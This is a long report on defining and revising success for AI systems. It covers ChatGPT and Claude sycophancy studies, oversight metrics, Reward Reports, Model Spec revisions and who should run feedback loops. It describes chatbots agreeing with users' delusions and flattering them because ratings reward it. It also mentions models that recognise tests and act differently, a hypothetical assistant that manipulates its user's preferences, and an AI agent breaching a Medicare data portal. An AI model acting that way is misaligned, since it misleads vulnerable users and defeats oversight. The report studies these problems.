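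The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. Stanford researchers examined the complete chat logs of 19 users, mostly conversations with GPT-4o. Newsbeast's *Η σκοτεινή πλευρά της ΑΙ* reports that more than 15 per cent of the users' messages showed signs of delusional thinking and that the chatbots agreed with more than half of those. OpenAI objected that the study covered a few people chosen because they had reported harm. Because of this selection, the logs can't show how common such conversations are, but they do show that the agreement went on for thousands of messages, which a test of single replies would miss. It remains unclear from the logs whether the chatbot started a delusion or fed one that already existed.

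Dai and colleagues speculate about why OpenAI acted so much faster on flattery than on delusions. On Twitter, likes and reposts made it obvious that thousands of people had the same complaint about flattery, whereas Reddit threads and magazine features presented delusions one person's story at a time. The researchers also accept that delusions are a harder problem.

OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying users after protests. It finally withdrew the model on 13 February 2026, saying that few people still used it. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved* adds that officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. It also quotes a man who says the model talked him out of suicide. Some users valued the same warmth that harmed others, so there was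 no single faulty part to remove. OpenAI took about eleven months after the emails to withdraw the model for good, compared with less than a week for the April update.

### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week in autumn 2025, 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, with some overlap.

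Such rare events are hard to count. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 per cent of messages, or 100 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If software detected 90 of those 100 but also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other messages, it would flag about 1,090 messages per million, and only about 8 per cent of those flags would be correct. If the rate of false alarms then doubled, the count would nearly double even if users' mental health had not changed. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods change.

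OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65 to 80 per cent. On deliberately difficult test conversations, compliance rose from 27 to 92 per cent for severe mental health symptoms and from 50 to 97 per cent for emotional reliance. But OpenAI uses the same guidelines to teach the model and to score it, so Goodhart's law applies to these figures as well. Clinicians who compared the updated model's replies with GPT-4o's found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones, and agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Their judgement is better evidence than the automated scores, although they belonged to a network of experts that had also helped OpenAI write ideal replies.

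Outside researchers have since found improvements too. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, describes a university study in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. It also says the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. The evidence that ChatGPT's replies have improved is now reasonably strong, but scores for replies don't measure whether its users are better off.

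Milder problems may also be much more common than emergencies. The Geek's *Люди всё чаще доверяют ChatGPT личную жизнь. В OpenAI заметили тревожную тенденцию* describes internal OpenAI documents first reported by the New York Times. According to the documents, users sought life advice in about 15 per cent of conversations, nearly half of which concerned relationships, and ChatGPT's advice can intensify a user's feelings instead of helping her step back. The 2025 estimates would not have counted a user who came away angrier with her sister, because she was not having a mental health emergency.

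OpenAI also still had commercial incentives. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

### Ratings and disempowerment in Claude conversations

The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues shows which kinds of harm user ratings can detect. They looked for the risk of what they call situational disempowerment, in which a user's beliefs become less accurate, or his judgements and actions no longer reflect his own values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government is following him, declare his partner "toxic", or script messages to her that he sends word for word.

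The conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger Claude model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare overall, but rates differed widely between topics. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. A company that monitored only the overall rate could see it fall just because more programmers had signed up.

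Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent they had taken an action that wasn't true to their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

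Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, approval was above average for those with potential for disempowerment and for those in which users had gone on to adopt a distorted belief. It was well below average where users had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't their own. This is probably because people give lower ratings when they recognise harm, and someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy doesn't think he has been harmed. Training on these ratings could therefore encourage delusions while discouraging messages that people regret.

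The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Some users may sincerely want a chatbot to decide for them.

Developers usually train chatbots with a reward model rather than raw ratings, so Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and used the reward model to pick the best. This didn't change the rate of disempowering replies much, so the reward model avoided the bias in the raw ratings but didn't correct the problem.

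### Keeping some measures out of training

An oversight metric is a measure that the people responsible for a system monitor but deliberately do not use to train it. For the benefits adviser, it could be the share of claims the office refuses. For a chatbot, it could be a survey of users' families about how they are doing. Because the system has not been trained to improve the metric, an improvement is more likely to be real.

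Choosing between versions by a metric optimises for that metric, even if it is kept out of training. OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the April update and narrowed them down to a handful, and the company released the one that users in the A/B test liked and came back to. Suppose three in ten candidate versions are flattering, and test users always prefer a flattering one. If the company tests a single candidate, it has a 30 per cent chance of releasing a flattering version. If it tests four and releases the favourite, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent, even if it never trained on ratings. A company should therefore use an oversight metric to check a version it has already chosen by other means.

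Keeping the metric out of training makes problems harder to fix, because engineers can't simply train the model to improve the number. They have to find the cause, fix it, and see whether the metric recovers. If they try 20 fixes and keep whichever improves the metric most, they have still turned it into a target.

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. During training, the developer subtracts a penalty whenever the chatbot agrees with a false belief, with the penalty just large enough to keep agreement from becoming more common than it was before training. In the first example above, the penalty would be one point and agreement would stay at 30 per cent. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test the method. The method also requires software that reliably detects agreement, and a chatbot trained to earn reward may learn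 forms of agreement that the software misses, such as leaving out inconvenient facts.

### Asking later, or asking someone else

A user may love a message at first and regret sending it a few days later. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction, and having chatbots check in with users from time to time. A company could ask a sample of users a week later whether they were glad they had followed the advice.

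Delayed ratings would detect regret, but they would be worse at detecting false beliefs, because most users who had adopted one still held it. They are also slow. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so answers collected after six months would be about a model it had already replaced at least twice. And if a company trained on the answers, its chatbot might learn to make people glad about bad decisions.

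If Shapira and colleagues are right that people are most biased when they rate replies to their own messages, developers could have strangers do the rating. A stranger is less likely to share a user's mistake about, say, her sister. But he also knows nothing about the sister and may still reward a reply for sounding kind.

### Letting testers stop a release

OpenAI's promise to block releases on qualitative evidence gives testers almost a veto. But testers also object to good models. Lambert notes that odd behaviour is common in new models and that what is wrong can be very hard to identify. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are harmful, and testers object to 8 of those and to 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Only 8 of their 26 objections are right, and managers may start to ignore the testers.

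Even so, the veto may be worthwhile. If each objection delays a release by two weeks for further tests, the company holds up 18 harmless updates to examine 8 harmful ones before hundreds of millions of people use them. The company can also use an objection to decide what to test. In April 2025, a remark that the model was too eager to validate people could have led OpenAI to write a sycophancy test before the release instead of after.

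Testers can only veto problems they experience. Someone who spends an afternoon with a model may notice flattery, but she won't see how it affects a lonely person over three months.

### Oversight as inquiry

Gasser and colleagues would assume that every measure will eventually fail. They describe a "measurement trap" in which tests of AI lose their value because developers and models adapt to them, and replacing each test with a harder one only delays the problem. They want oversight bodies whose main job is to ask whether the tests still measure what people care about.

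They compare the problem to the Hubble Space Telescope, whose mirror passed its tests before launch but then produced blurred pictures. The instrument used to check the mirror was faulty, and there was no effective independent check. OpenAI's A/B test failed in a similar way, because adding more test users would only have given stronger evidence that people liked flattery.

They first propose regular reviews in which engineers, independent researchers and affected users ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure, instead of whether a number has gone up. Second, they propose using several measures that constrain one another, without combining them into a single score. Third, they propose studying how measures decay. Warning signs include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, leading systems that all score alike, and test results that improve while real-world outcomes do not. Each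 major set of tests would also have a sunset clause and lapse unless somebody shows that it still works.

Gasser and colleagues are most convincing on the need for independent checks, but they overstate how automatic the decay is. They write that nothing stands between an evaluation and the model's adaptation to it, but testing a model does not change it. Somebody has to train on the results or use them to choose a version, as people at OpenAI decided to do with ratings, and they can decide otherwise. The stronger point is that some models can recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently without any retraining.

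Using several measures also helps only if they fail in different ways. OpenAI had many favourable measures in April 2025, but none of them covered sycophancy. The testers' unease was the one independent check, and it conflicted with the rest. The kind of review Gasser and colleagues propose might have given it more weight, but somebody would still have had to decide which evidence to believe. Gasser and colleagues concede that existing institutions can't yet do this work.

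Sunset clauses make slow social effects harder to track. If a company replaces its measure of emotional reliance every year, it can't tell whether reliance has grown over five years. It can reduce this problem by running the old and new measures side by side for several months, and by continuing to record the old one after it is no longer used in decisions.

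## Procedures for revising the definition of success

If an organisation changes its definition of success in private, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. A written procedure helps by setting out in advance who may reconsider the definition, when they must do so, and what record they must leave. One detailed proposal is the Reward Report, a document format that Gilbert and colleagues published in 2023.

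### What goes into a Reward Report

A Reward Report has six parts:

1. System details: who runs the system, since when, and how to contact them.
2. Optimisation intent: what the system is for, which measures it is trained on, which measures people only watch, and how similar systems have gone wrong.
3. Institutional interface: whose work the system takes over, whom it affects, and how they can contest its decisions.
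4. Implementation: the reward, the data and the algorithm.
5. Evaluation: how the developers tested the system, and how far those tests apply to real use.
6. System maintenance: when the team will revisit the report, what would make it do so sooner, and a log of changes.

In the second part, designers list performance metrics separately from oversight metrics. Any measure they use to tune the system counts as a performance metric, even if it isn't in the reward. By that rule, the A/B test results that OpenAI used to choose its April 2025 update were performance metrics. Designers also explain why they left each oversight metric out of the reward and why somebody needs to watch it.

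The sixth part describes the revision procedure. The reporting cadence is how often the team revisits the report, even if nothing seems wrong. Update triggers, fixed in advance, force an earlier review, for example when a metric crosses a safety limit or when a group with the power to demand an audit does so. The changelog records each change and the reason for it. Designers also write down what they expect a change to do, so they can check at the next review whether they were right.

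Gilbert and colleagues illustrate this with an invented traffic controller that directs self-driving cars to smooth out stop-and-go traffic at a freeway exit in Oakland. The state transport department and two cities agree to meet about every six weeks. In April, officials report that the system holds back diesel vehicles, so they add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics. In May, the new metric shows a significant fall in diesel traffic at the exit, but they change nothing. In June, people in a neighbouring city complain about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles on residential streets. The two cities call an emergency meeting, and officials trace the problem by reading through the changelog.

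The log made the cause easy to find, but the metric had already changed four weeks before the meeting. If the agencies had agreed to hold a review whenever diesel traffic fell by, say, 15 per cent, they might have acted before the complaints. Their list of triggers does include less obvious events, such as a new city ordinance or high staff turnover in the public works departments, which can change what the cities want from the controller even if its performance stays the same.

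A real example is MovieLens, a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. Gilbert and colleagues reconstructed its changelog from a published history. Before version 4.0, the site ranked films only by the rating it predicted a user would give, and the researchers judged their models mainly by accuracy. From version 4.0, the site gave popularity a tenth of the weight in the ranking, because there was evidence that this made users more satisfied. The researchers also began to evaluate how varied the recommendations were.

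### The gaps in BlenderBot 3's report

Gilbert and colleagues also compiled a report on BlenderBot 3, with help from the Meta team that built it. The chatbot's purpose was still unsettled. It might be to keep up a conversation, learn from users' feedback, or do some of both within safety limits. Meta could change the priorities after release.

Most of the maintenance section describes what Meta had not decided or published. Meta hadn't announced how often it would retrain the model, and its reasons for retraining were unclear. The report speculates that a public scandal might force a review, but the design team had specified no such trigger. By January 2023, five months after release, there were no updates to log. A user who objected to a reply could do little except vote it down and say why.

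Those votes were also a poor basis for revising the definition of success, because most messages received no reaction. Users reacted positively to only about 4 per cent of the larger model's messages, and flagged about 1 per cent as off-topic and another 1 per cent as nonsensical. The chatbot may therefore have been much worse than its ratings suggested.

BlenderBot 3 was a research project, so an empty log after five months doesn't prove neglect. The report was still useful because it showed which decisions nobody had made, but it could not force Meta to make them. In their 2022 white paper, Gilbert and colleagues recommended Reward Reports as part of external oversight in safety-critical fields, so that third parties could audit design choices and people could challenge them in court. A company that writes a report only for itself faces no pressure from such audits or court challenges.

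Mehta and colleagues, who include one of the format's inventors, add that Reward Reports don't track performance on key metrics over time. They suggest sorting users' comments by a standard set of measures and feeding the results into each new edition. Without regular measurements like these, a reader of the changelog learns what the team decided but can't easily see whether performance improved.

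### A changelog entry for personal advice

Suppose a company launched a chatbot for office tasks, and users have begun to ask it about their marriages and friendships. A useful entry might look like this (all the details are invented):

| Field | Entry for version 1.4, 9 March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Personal advice exceeded 10 per cent of conversations for a second month. It was 11 per cent in February and 4 per cent at launch. |
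| Evidence | The team surveyed 2,000 users a week after they had asked for personal advice, and 640 answered. Of these, 122 (19 per cent) regretted acting on the reply, compared with 6 per cent for office tasks. |
| Old standard | The user leaves with a usable answer. Measure: thumbs-up on rated replies, now 88 per cent. |
| New standard | For personal advice, the user makes a decision she still stands by a week later. Measure: the share who regret it. The team will not train on this figure or use it to choose between versions. |
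| Change to the system | The chatbot asks how the other person might see the matter before it suggests what to do. |
| Expectation | By June, thumbs-up falls to about 80 per cent and regret to below 12 per cent. If regret doesn't fall, the team looks for the cause and reports it. |
| Still published | Thumbs-up for all conversations, calculated as before. |
| Objection | A family counsellor on the user panel said that people who have come to believe something false won't regret it. Counsellors will therefore also read 200 conversations a month from users who agreed to this. |
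| Next review | 7 September 2026, or earlier if the panel asks. |

The expectation is the most valuable line. Because the team predicted a fall in thumbs-up ratings, nobody can later present that fall as proof that the new standard failed. The team also can't claim success if regret stays at 19 per cent. The objection is worth recording too, so that the next reviewer knows where the new measure is weakest.

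### OpenAI's Model Spec and its revisions

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company revises the Spec, its public standard for how its models should behave. Any employee can propose a change, and a group from teams such as research, product, safety and law approves the final text. Most changes start with public feedback, problems that staff notice, new safety policies or new products. The Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of OpenAI's current models. That lead time is practical for training but too short for a goal such as protecting users' friendships over several years.

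OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that the company revises its Model Spec in response to how people use ChatGPT. In October 2025 it extended the Spec's guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. It also added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could increase isolation or emotional reliance. The section has the highest level of authority in the Spec, so neither users nor business customers can switch it off. This changes what counts as success, because a reply that pleases a lonely user but makes him more dependent is now a failure. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and in August 2026 it clarified how the chatbot should relate to teenagers.

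The Spec covers less than a Reward Report does. OpenAI says the Spec describes the model, not the whole product. It sets out how the model should reply, but not what should then happen in users' lives. The release notes list what changed, but they rarely include the evidence that led to a change or the effects OpenAI expects it to have.

In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. But the sources of revision it lists for the Spec include no comparable trigger, such as a level of emotional reliance that would require a review.

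OpenAI says that when training accidentally teaches a model to behave in a way that conflicts with the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. Sometimes the Spec is at fault because its writers didn't foresee a case. But a company could also change its spec so that a failure no longer counts as one.

### Letting society set the limits

Companies that choose their own standards may never adopt one that limits their growth. In *Accountability Infrastructure*, Lubin and Gilbert (2023) propose that society should set limits on the effects of large platforms, among which they include chatbots as well as social media. They distinguish three feedback loops. Platforms already run an "experience" loop, which tracks how users respond to the product. A "standards" loop also exists, but it is largely implicit because nobody directly assesses the wider harms.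 Platforms lack a "goals" loop, in which some public mechanism would decide how much harm to a population is too much.

The company stays free to pursue profit within those limits:

choose the most profitable version for which harm to every group ≤ the limit for that group

Suppose the limit is that no group's wellbeing may fall by more than 0.05 standard deviations, and a company has three versions of a feed:

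| Version | Time spent | Wellbeing, all users | Wellbeing, teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6% | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| B | +4% | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| C | +1% | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The limit requires the company to reject A because of its effect on teenagers, although the average for all users looks fine. It doesn't require the company to choose C, the best option for teenagers, so the company may choose B.

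Lubin and Gilbert would start with mental health and trust between people, because they think people broadly agree that both matter. Short questionnaires already exist for each. For trust, researchers have long asked whether "most people can be trusted". Platforms could add such questions to their A/B tests and to comparisons with holdout groups, who keep an older version. If users of the new version did worse, the platform would restore the last version that had passed.

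A company's duties would grow with its number of monthly users. At 1 million it would submit a plan, at 10 million it would collect data, at 50 million it would face enforceable assessments every quarter, and at 100 million it would face them every month. Evaluators independent of the product teams would do the analysis. The last of the proposal's nine steps is to revise the scheme itself, including its list of harms and the size of effect that requires action.

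The holdout groups have the same weakness as any A/B test of a social effect, because their members still have friends who use the new version. Lubin and Gilbert are also too confident that trust is an apolitical goal. If a chatbot taught people to recognise fraud, fewer of them might say that most people can be trusted, and their lower trust might be justified. The proposal works best for harms that nearly everyone wants to prevent. It helps less when people disagree about what counts as harm, as they do over whether children should learn to write without AI.

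### Who gets to decide

The developer, a regulator, the people affected or a sample of the public could each decide what counts as success.

| Who decides | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the system and can change it quickly | Gains from a standard it already meets |
| Regulator | Can bind every company | Is often slow, and depends on companies for information |
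| Affected community | Knows the costs at first hand | May disagree internally, and its best-organised members may dominate |
| Deliberating sample of the public | Has time to weigh evidence, and little stake in the product | Is expensive to convene, and usually only gives advice |

The developer has the most power by default. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of that document, notes that whoever controls the top level of the spec's hierarchy can change all the other rules. OpenAI has since renamed that level, but its employees still approve the changes.

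Bondi and colleagues would let the community that a system affects make the decision. Their approach suits the city's benefits adviser, because the council can find the older residents, their families and the charities that help them. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot with a billion users, because they have little in common and their use also affects people who don't use it.

For a system of that size, it may be better to have a sample of the public deliberate. An organiser might draw 100 people by lottery, matched to the population by age, income and region. Over several weekends they would question the developer, researchers and people who say the system harmed them, and then recommend a standard. Unlike survey respondents, they could change their minds after hearing how a rule would burden other people.

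These groups can also share the work. Lubin and Gilbert want companies to do the measuring but not to choose what they measure. They say the criteria should reflect the will of the affected public, yet they would prefer a body of experts to choose the metrics. Experts can judge whether a questionnaire detects depression, but how much depression a society should tolerate in exchange for a popular product is a question of values, and a panel of citizens has at least as good a claim as experts to answer it.

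### A thousand people and the Model Spec

OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it wanted to consider much broader public input. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the results of asking roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

Participants, who didn't read the Spec, each ranked four possible replies to between 5 and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

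The 80 per cent agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI counted agreement on one pair of replies at a time, random rankings would have agreed half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model applying the Spec had learned from data about human preferences, so its agreement with participants may come partly from that training rather than from the Spec.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a model suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they would bring its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed that participants would want ChatGPT to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method didn't pick up this preference. However, the second method wouldn't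 work with a million participants, because a researcher couldn't read all their responses.

OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. The release notes for the Spec's September 2025 update list "several other improvements based on public input", so the exercise changed the text within weeks. However, OpenAI says public input is less likely to change rules higher in the hierarchy, so participants had the least influence over the most important rules.

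The participants worked alone, so the exercise was a survey rather than a deliberation. They judged each case separately and could, for example, rate erotic content without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. OpenAI didn't ask them afterward whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. It acknowledges most of these limits and has published the data, so other researchers can check its conclusions. The exercise is good evidence that a company can collect ordinary people's views on concrete cases and use them to edit a standard, but it doesn't show that the public would endorse the result.

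### Telling a revision from an excuse

A 1970 law requires US government agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. Mehta and colleagues report that the resulting statements often became justifications for a project's effects instead of a way of holding anyone accountable for them. A changelog could go the same way. Three tests help to separate a legitimate revision from an excuse:

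- The reason for the change would still hold if the result had been good.
- The organisation keeps reporting the old measure.
- The people who bear the cost of the change have a say in it.

In the first of two proposals in the city with the benefits adviser, an official suggests counting allowances paid instead of claims filed, while keeping the rule that the figure may not fall by more than a tenth. Her reason is that a refused claim doesn't help anyone heat their home, which is true whatever the numbers are. The city would still publish the number of claims, and she takes the proposal to a pensioners' group before the council votes. The proposal passes all three tests. It would also make the city look worse, because awards to residents over 70 have fallen from about 285 a month to 251, below the new floor of about 257.

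Another official had made a different proposal when claims first fell, and it fails all three tests. He wanted to judge the adviser by the accuracy of its answers, which was above target, because the adviser can't make anyone fill in a form. That was equally true at launch, but he raised it only after the city had missed its target, and he probably wouldn't have suggested ignoring claims if they had risen. He also wanted to drop claims from the monthly report, and he hadn't spoken to any of the people who were going without the allowance.

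The first test allows an organisation to learn from bad news. Disappointing results often lead people to notice a flaw in their standard, and the flaw is real if they can explain it without mentioning the results. But a clever manager can usually think of such an explanation after seeing the results. Dated predictions make this harder, because readers can compare the explanation with what the manager wrote before the results came in.

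The second test also applies when a standard becomes stricter. OpenAI publishes scores for how well successive models comply with the Model Spec, and acknowledges that older models score slightly worse partly because it measures them against newer policies. Scoring each model against both the current Spec and the one in force at its release would distinguish improvements in behaviour from the effect of the changed standard.

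A procedure passes the third test if people can use it to delay the change, force a review or vote on it. An invitation to comment is not enough. The US agencies had to answer every comment they received, but they could still build exactly what they had planned. Mehta and colleagues cite a project from 2020 that received about 59,000 comments.

The Turkish school where pupils used GPT Base would be a harder case. Suppose its head teacher saw the fall in exam marks and only then argued that pupils should take exams with AI, since they will always have it. Her timing is suspicious, but the argument could be right. The change could be legitimate if the school kept a closed-book exam alongside the new one and gave pupils and parents a vote. It could still be a mistake, because the tests assess how an organisation reached its new standard, not whether the standard is good.

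### When the system changes the people who judge it

Giving people a say assumes that their wishes are their own. Großmann worried that AI may shift the values by which people judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. The paper uses θₜ for a person's state of mind at step t, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and lets the AI's actions change it. The same person can then score the same action differently at different times.

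In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. At first Bob scores this at −100. Once it has changed him, he scores it at +100. Suppose that showing him nothing scores 0, and that the system runs for ten rounds:

| Whose preferences count | Formula | Show conspiracies every time | Show none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Σ R(θₜ) | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
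| Bob's at the start | Σ R(θ₀) | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | Σ R(θ_end) | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 0 |

A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, judged at each moment by his preferences at the time, will convert him, because nine good rounds outweigh one bad one. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning do nearly the same thing, since each click they count reflects the user's preferences at the time. Making the system plan less far ahead can help, because the initial dissatisfaction then outweighs the later gain, but it can create other incentives to influence people.

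Judging by earlier preferences would protect Bob here, but it can also lock people into those preferences. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the company asked for his views, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he still approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

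Judging an AI system by people's later preferences leaves room for them to grow, but it also counts any successful manipulation as a success. For example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes her. She ends up eating badly but feeling content, and she endorses what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her when she made the original request.

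A third option is to ask what Alice would want if she were well informed, including about how the assistant had changed her. This explains why her contentment doesn't settle the matter. But nobody can observe those preferences, so someone has to decide what information she needs and guess how she would respond. A developer could easily conclude that a well-informed Alice would like its product. Bondi and colleagues add that people's preferences also depend on their circumstances and might be different in better ones.

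Even full information sometimes doesn't settle which preferences to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. He could know this in advance and still not know whether to satisfy his present preferences or the ones he would have as a poet.

We can't use the scores to settle which preferences should count either. Suppose the system gives Bob ten piano lessons instead of conspiracy content. He hates the first lesson and loves the other nine, so the numbers are the same as before, yet most people would approve. The two cases differ in how the change came about and whether it was good for him, and neither is in the table. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what the AI should aim for when preferences change. All of them either allow undesirable influence or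 are so cautious that in many settings the system may do nothing.

They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends and relatives whose wishes change. An organisation can at least collect evidence of users' earlier wishes, their present wishes and the judgement of a well-briefed panel before it revises a standard. If all three support the revision, it is fairly safe. If they conflict, the panel should also hear how the system might have caused users' wishes to change.

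An assistant could do something similar for one person. When Alice asks for fast food in March, it could show her what she wrote in January and why, and then let her choose. This would respect her present wishes while letting her consider her earlier reasons. It would work less well if the assistant had spent the two months in between persuading her to dismiss those reasons.

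## Who runs the feedback loop, and what the law requires

Whoever runs a feedback loop decides which effects to look for and what to do about them. Dai and colleagues call the system's operator a first-party administrator, an organisation that uses the system a second-party administrator, and an outsider such as a regulator or a charity a third-party administrator. For the city's benefits adviser, these could be the supplier, the council and a pensioners' charity.

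| | Operator | Organisation that uses the system | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Conversations, ratings and the date of every update | What happens to its own clients or staff | What people report, and whatever the law lets it demand |
| Power over the system | Can change or withdraw it | Can restrict its use, press the supplier or cancel | Can go to the press, the courts or legislators; some regulators can order changes |
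| Incentive to look | Strong for faults that lose customers, weak for harms that customers like | Strong for faults that cost it money, weaker if it has to defend the purchase | Strong, as long as somebody pays |

### The case for each administrator

The operator can act fastest. When users complained about GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI could withdraw the update itself, which an outsider could not have done. But Dai and colleagues warn that an operator may define the problem too narrowly, ignore the results or keep them private, as Facebook did with its research on the ranking change.

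An organisation that uses the system can see what happens after a conversation ends. The council pays the heating allowance, so it knows who received one, and the supplier has a reason to respond to the council because it wants its contract renewed. However, one council can't tell whether the adviser causes the same trouble in other cities. Private use of a chatbot involves no such organisation, so if a widower talks to ChatGPT every evening, no employer or council sees how he is doing. This gap is serious because most consumer use of ChatGPT has nothing to do with paid work.

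An outsider can ask questions that neither the operator nor its customers want answered, and can include people who don't use the system. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran a study called RegretsReporter, in which volunteers used a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of those videos, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether the study led it to change its algorithm. FairFare, which collects pay data from rideshare drivers, had a clearer effect. Drivers used its figures to organise, and the figures influenced legislation.

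Dai and colleagues think outsiders have the most influence when they combine reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to reply. The process focuses on settling individual cases, and Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from patterns in the complaints. By contrast, the health agencies that run the US vaccine database look for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several that way.

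Funding is the main weakness of outsiders. Foundations pay for many independent audits, and the auditors often disappear when the grants end. UberCheats, a browser extension that once won praise, no longer exists. A slow social effect may take five years to appear, longer than many grants last.

### Dividing the work

Each administrator sees only part of the problem. Suppose an update on 3 March makes the adviser list eleven documents instead of two. The supplier knows the date but sees satisfied users. The council sees claims fall in April but may blame the weather. The charity hears from a dozen people who gave up but can't tell whether they are typical. Anyone with all three records could identify the likely cause in an afternoon.

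The best arrangement is therefore probably for the operator to keep the logs and make repairs, the organisations that use the system to measure outcomes, and an outsider to choose some of the questions and check the answers. The operator then can't avoid a subject simply by not measuring it. The drawback is that information has to pass between organisations that have reasons to withhold it.

Pratt and Tanjaya write in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that a company that makes a model may not see how people use the products other firms build on it. Those firms have the data, but privacy rules or fear of competitors may stop them from sharing it. They add that researchers and policymakers need all this information but may have access to none of it. Pratt and Tanjaya found that model companies collect some information about the effects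 of their models but generally don't publish it, even in aggregate. They also warn of "finger-pointing" when nobody has agreed who is responsible. Organizations that divide the work need a written agreement on who must inform whom, and how soon.

### A breach in June and a warning in September

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

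The government didn't know about the breach until September, so it could not investigate or decide whether to warn patients before then. The right remedy depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach. If it knew in June, a legal deadline for telling the victim would have removed most of the delay. If it found out much later, a deadline that starts on discovery would have helped less, and better detection by OpenAI or the portal's managers would have helped more.

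A data breach has obvious victims to notify, but if a chatbot gradually led people to stop seeing their doctors, it would be unclear whom the company should tell.

### What practitioners say is missing

Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' views on monitoring for NIST AI 800-4, their March 2026 report. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. From this material they derived six categories of monitoring:

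- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operations: does the service remain reliable across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is the system clear to the people who use it, and are its outputs good?
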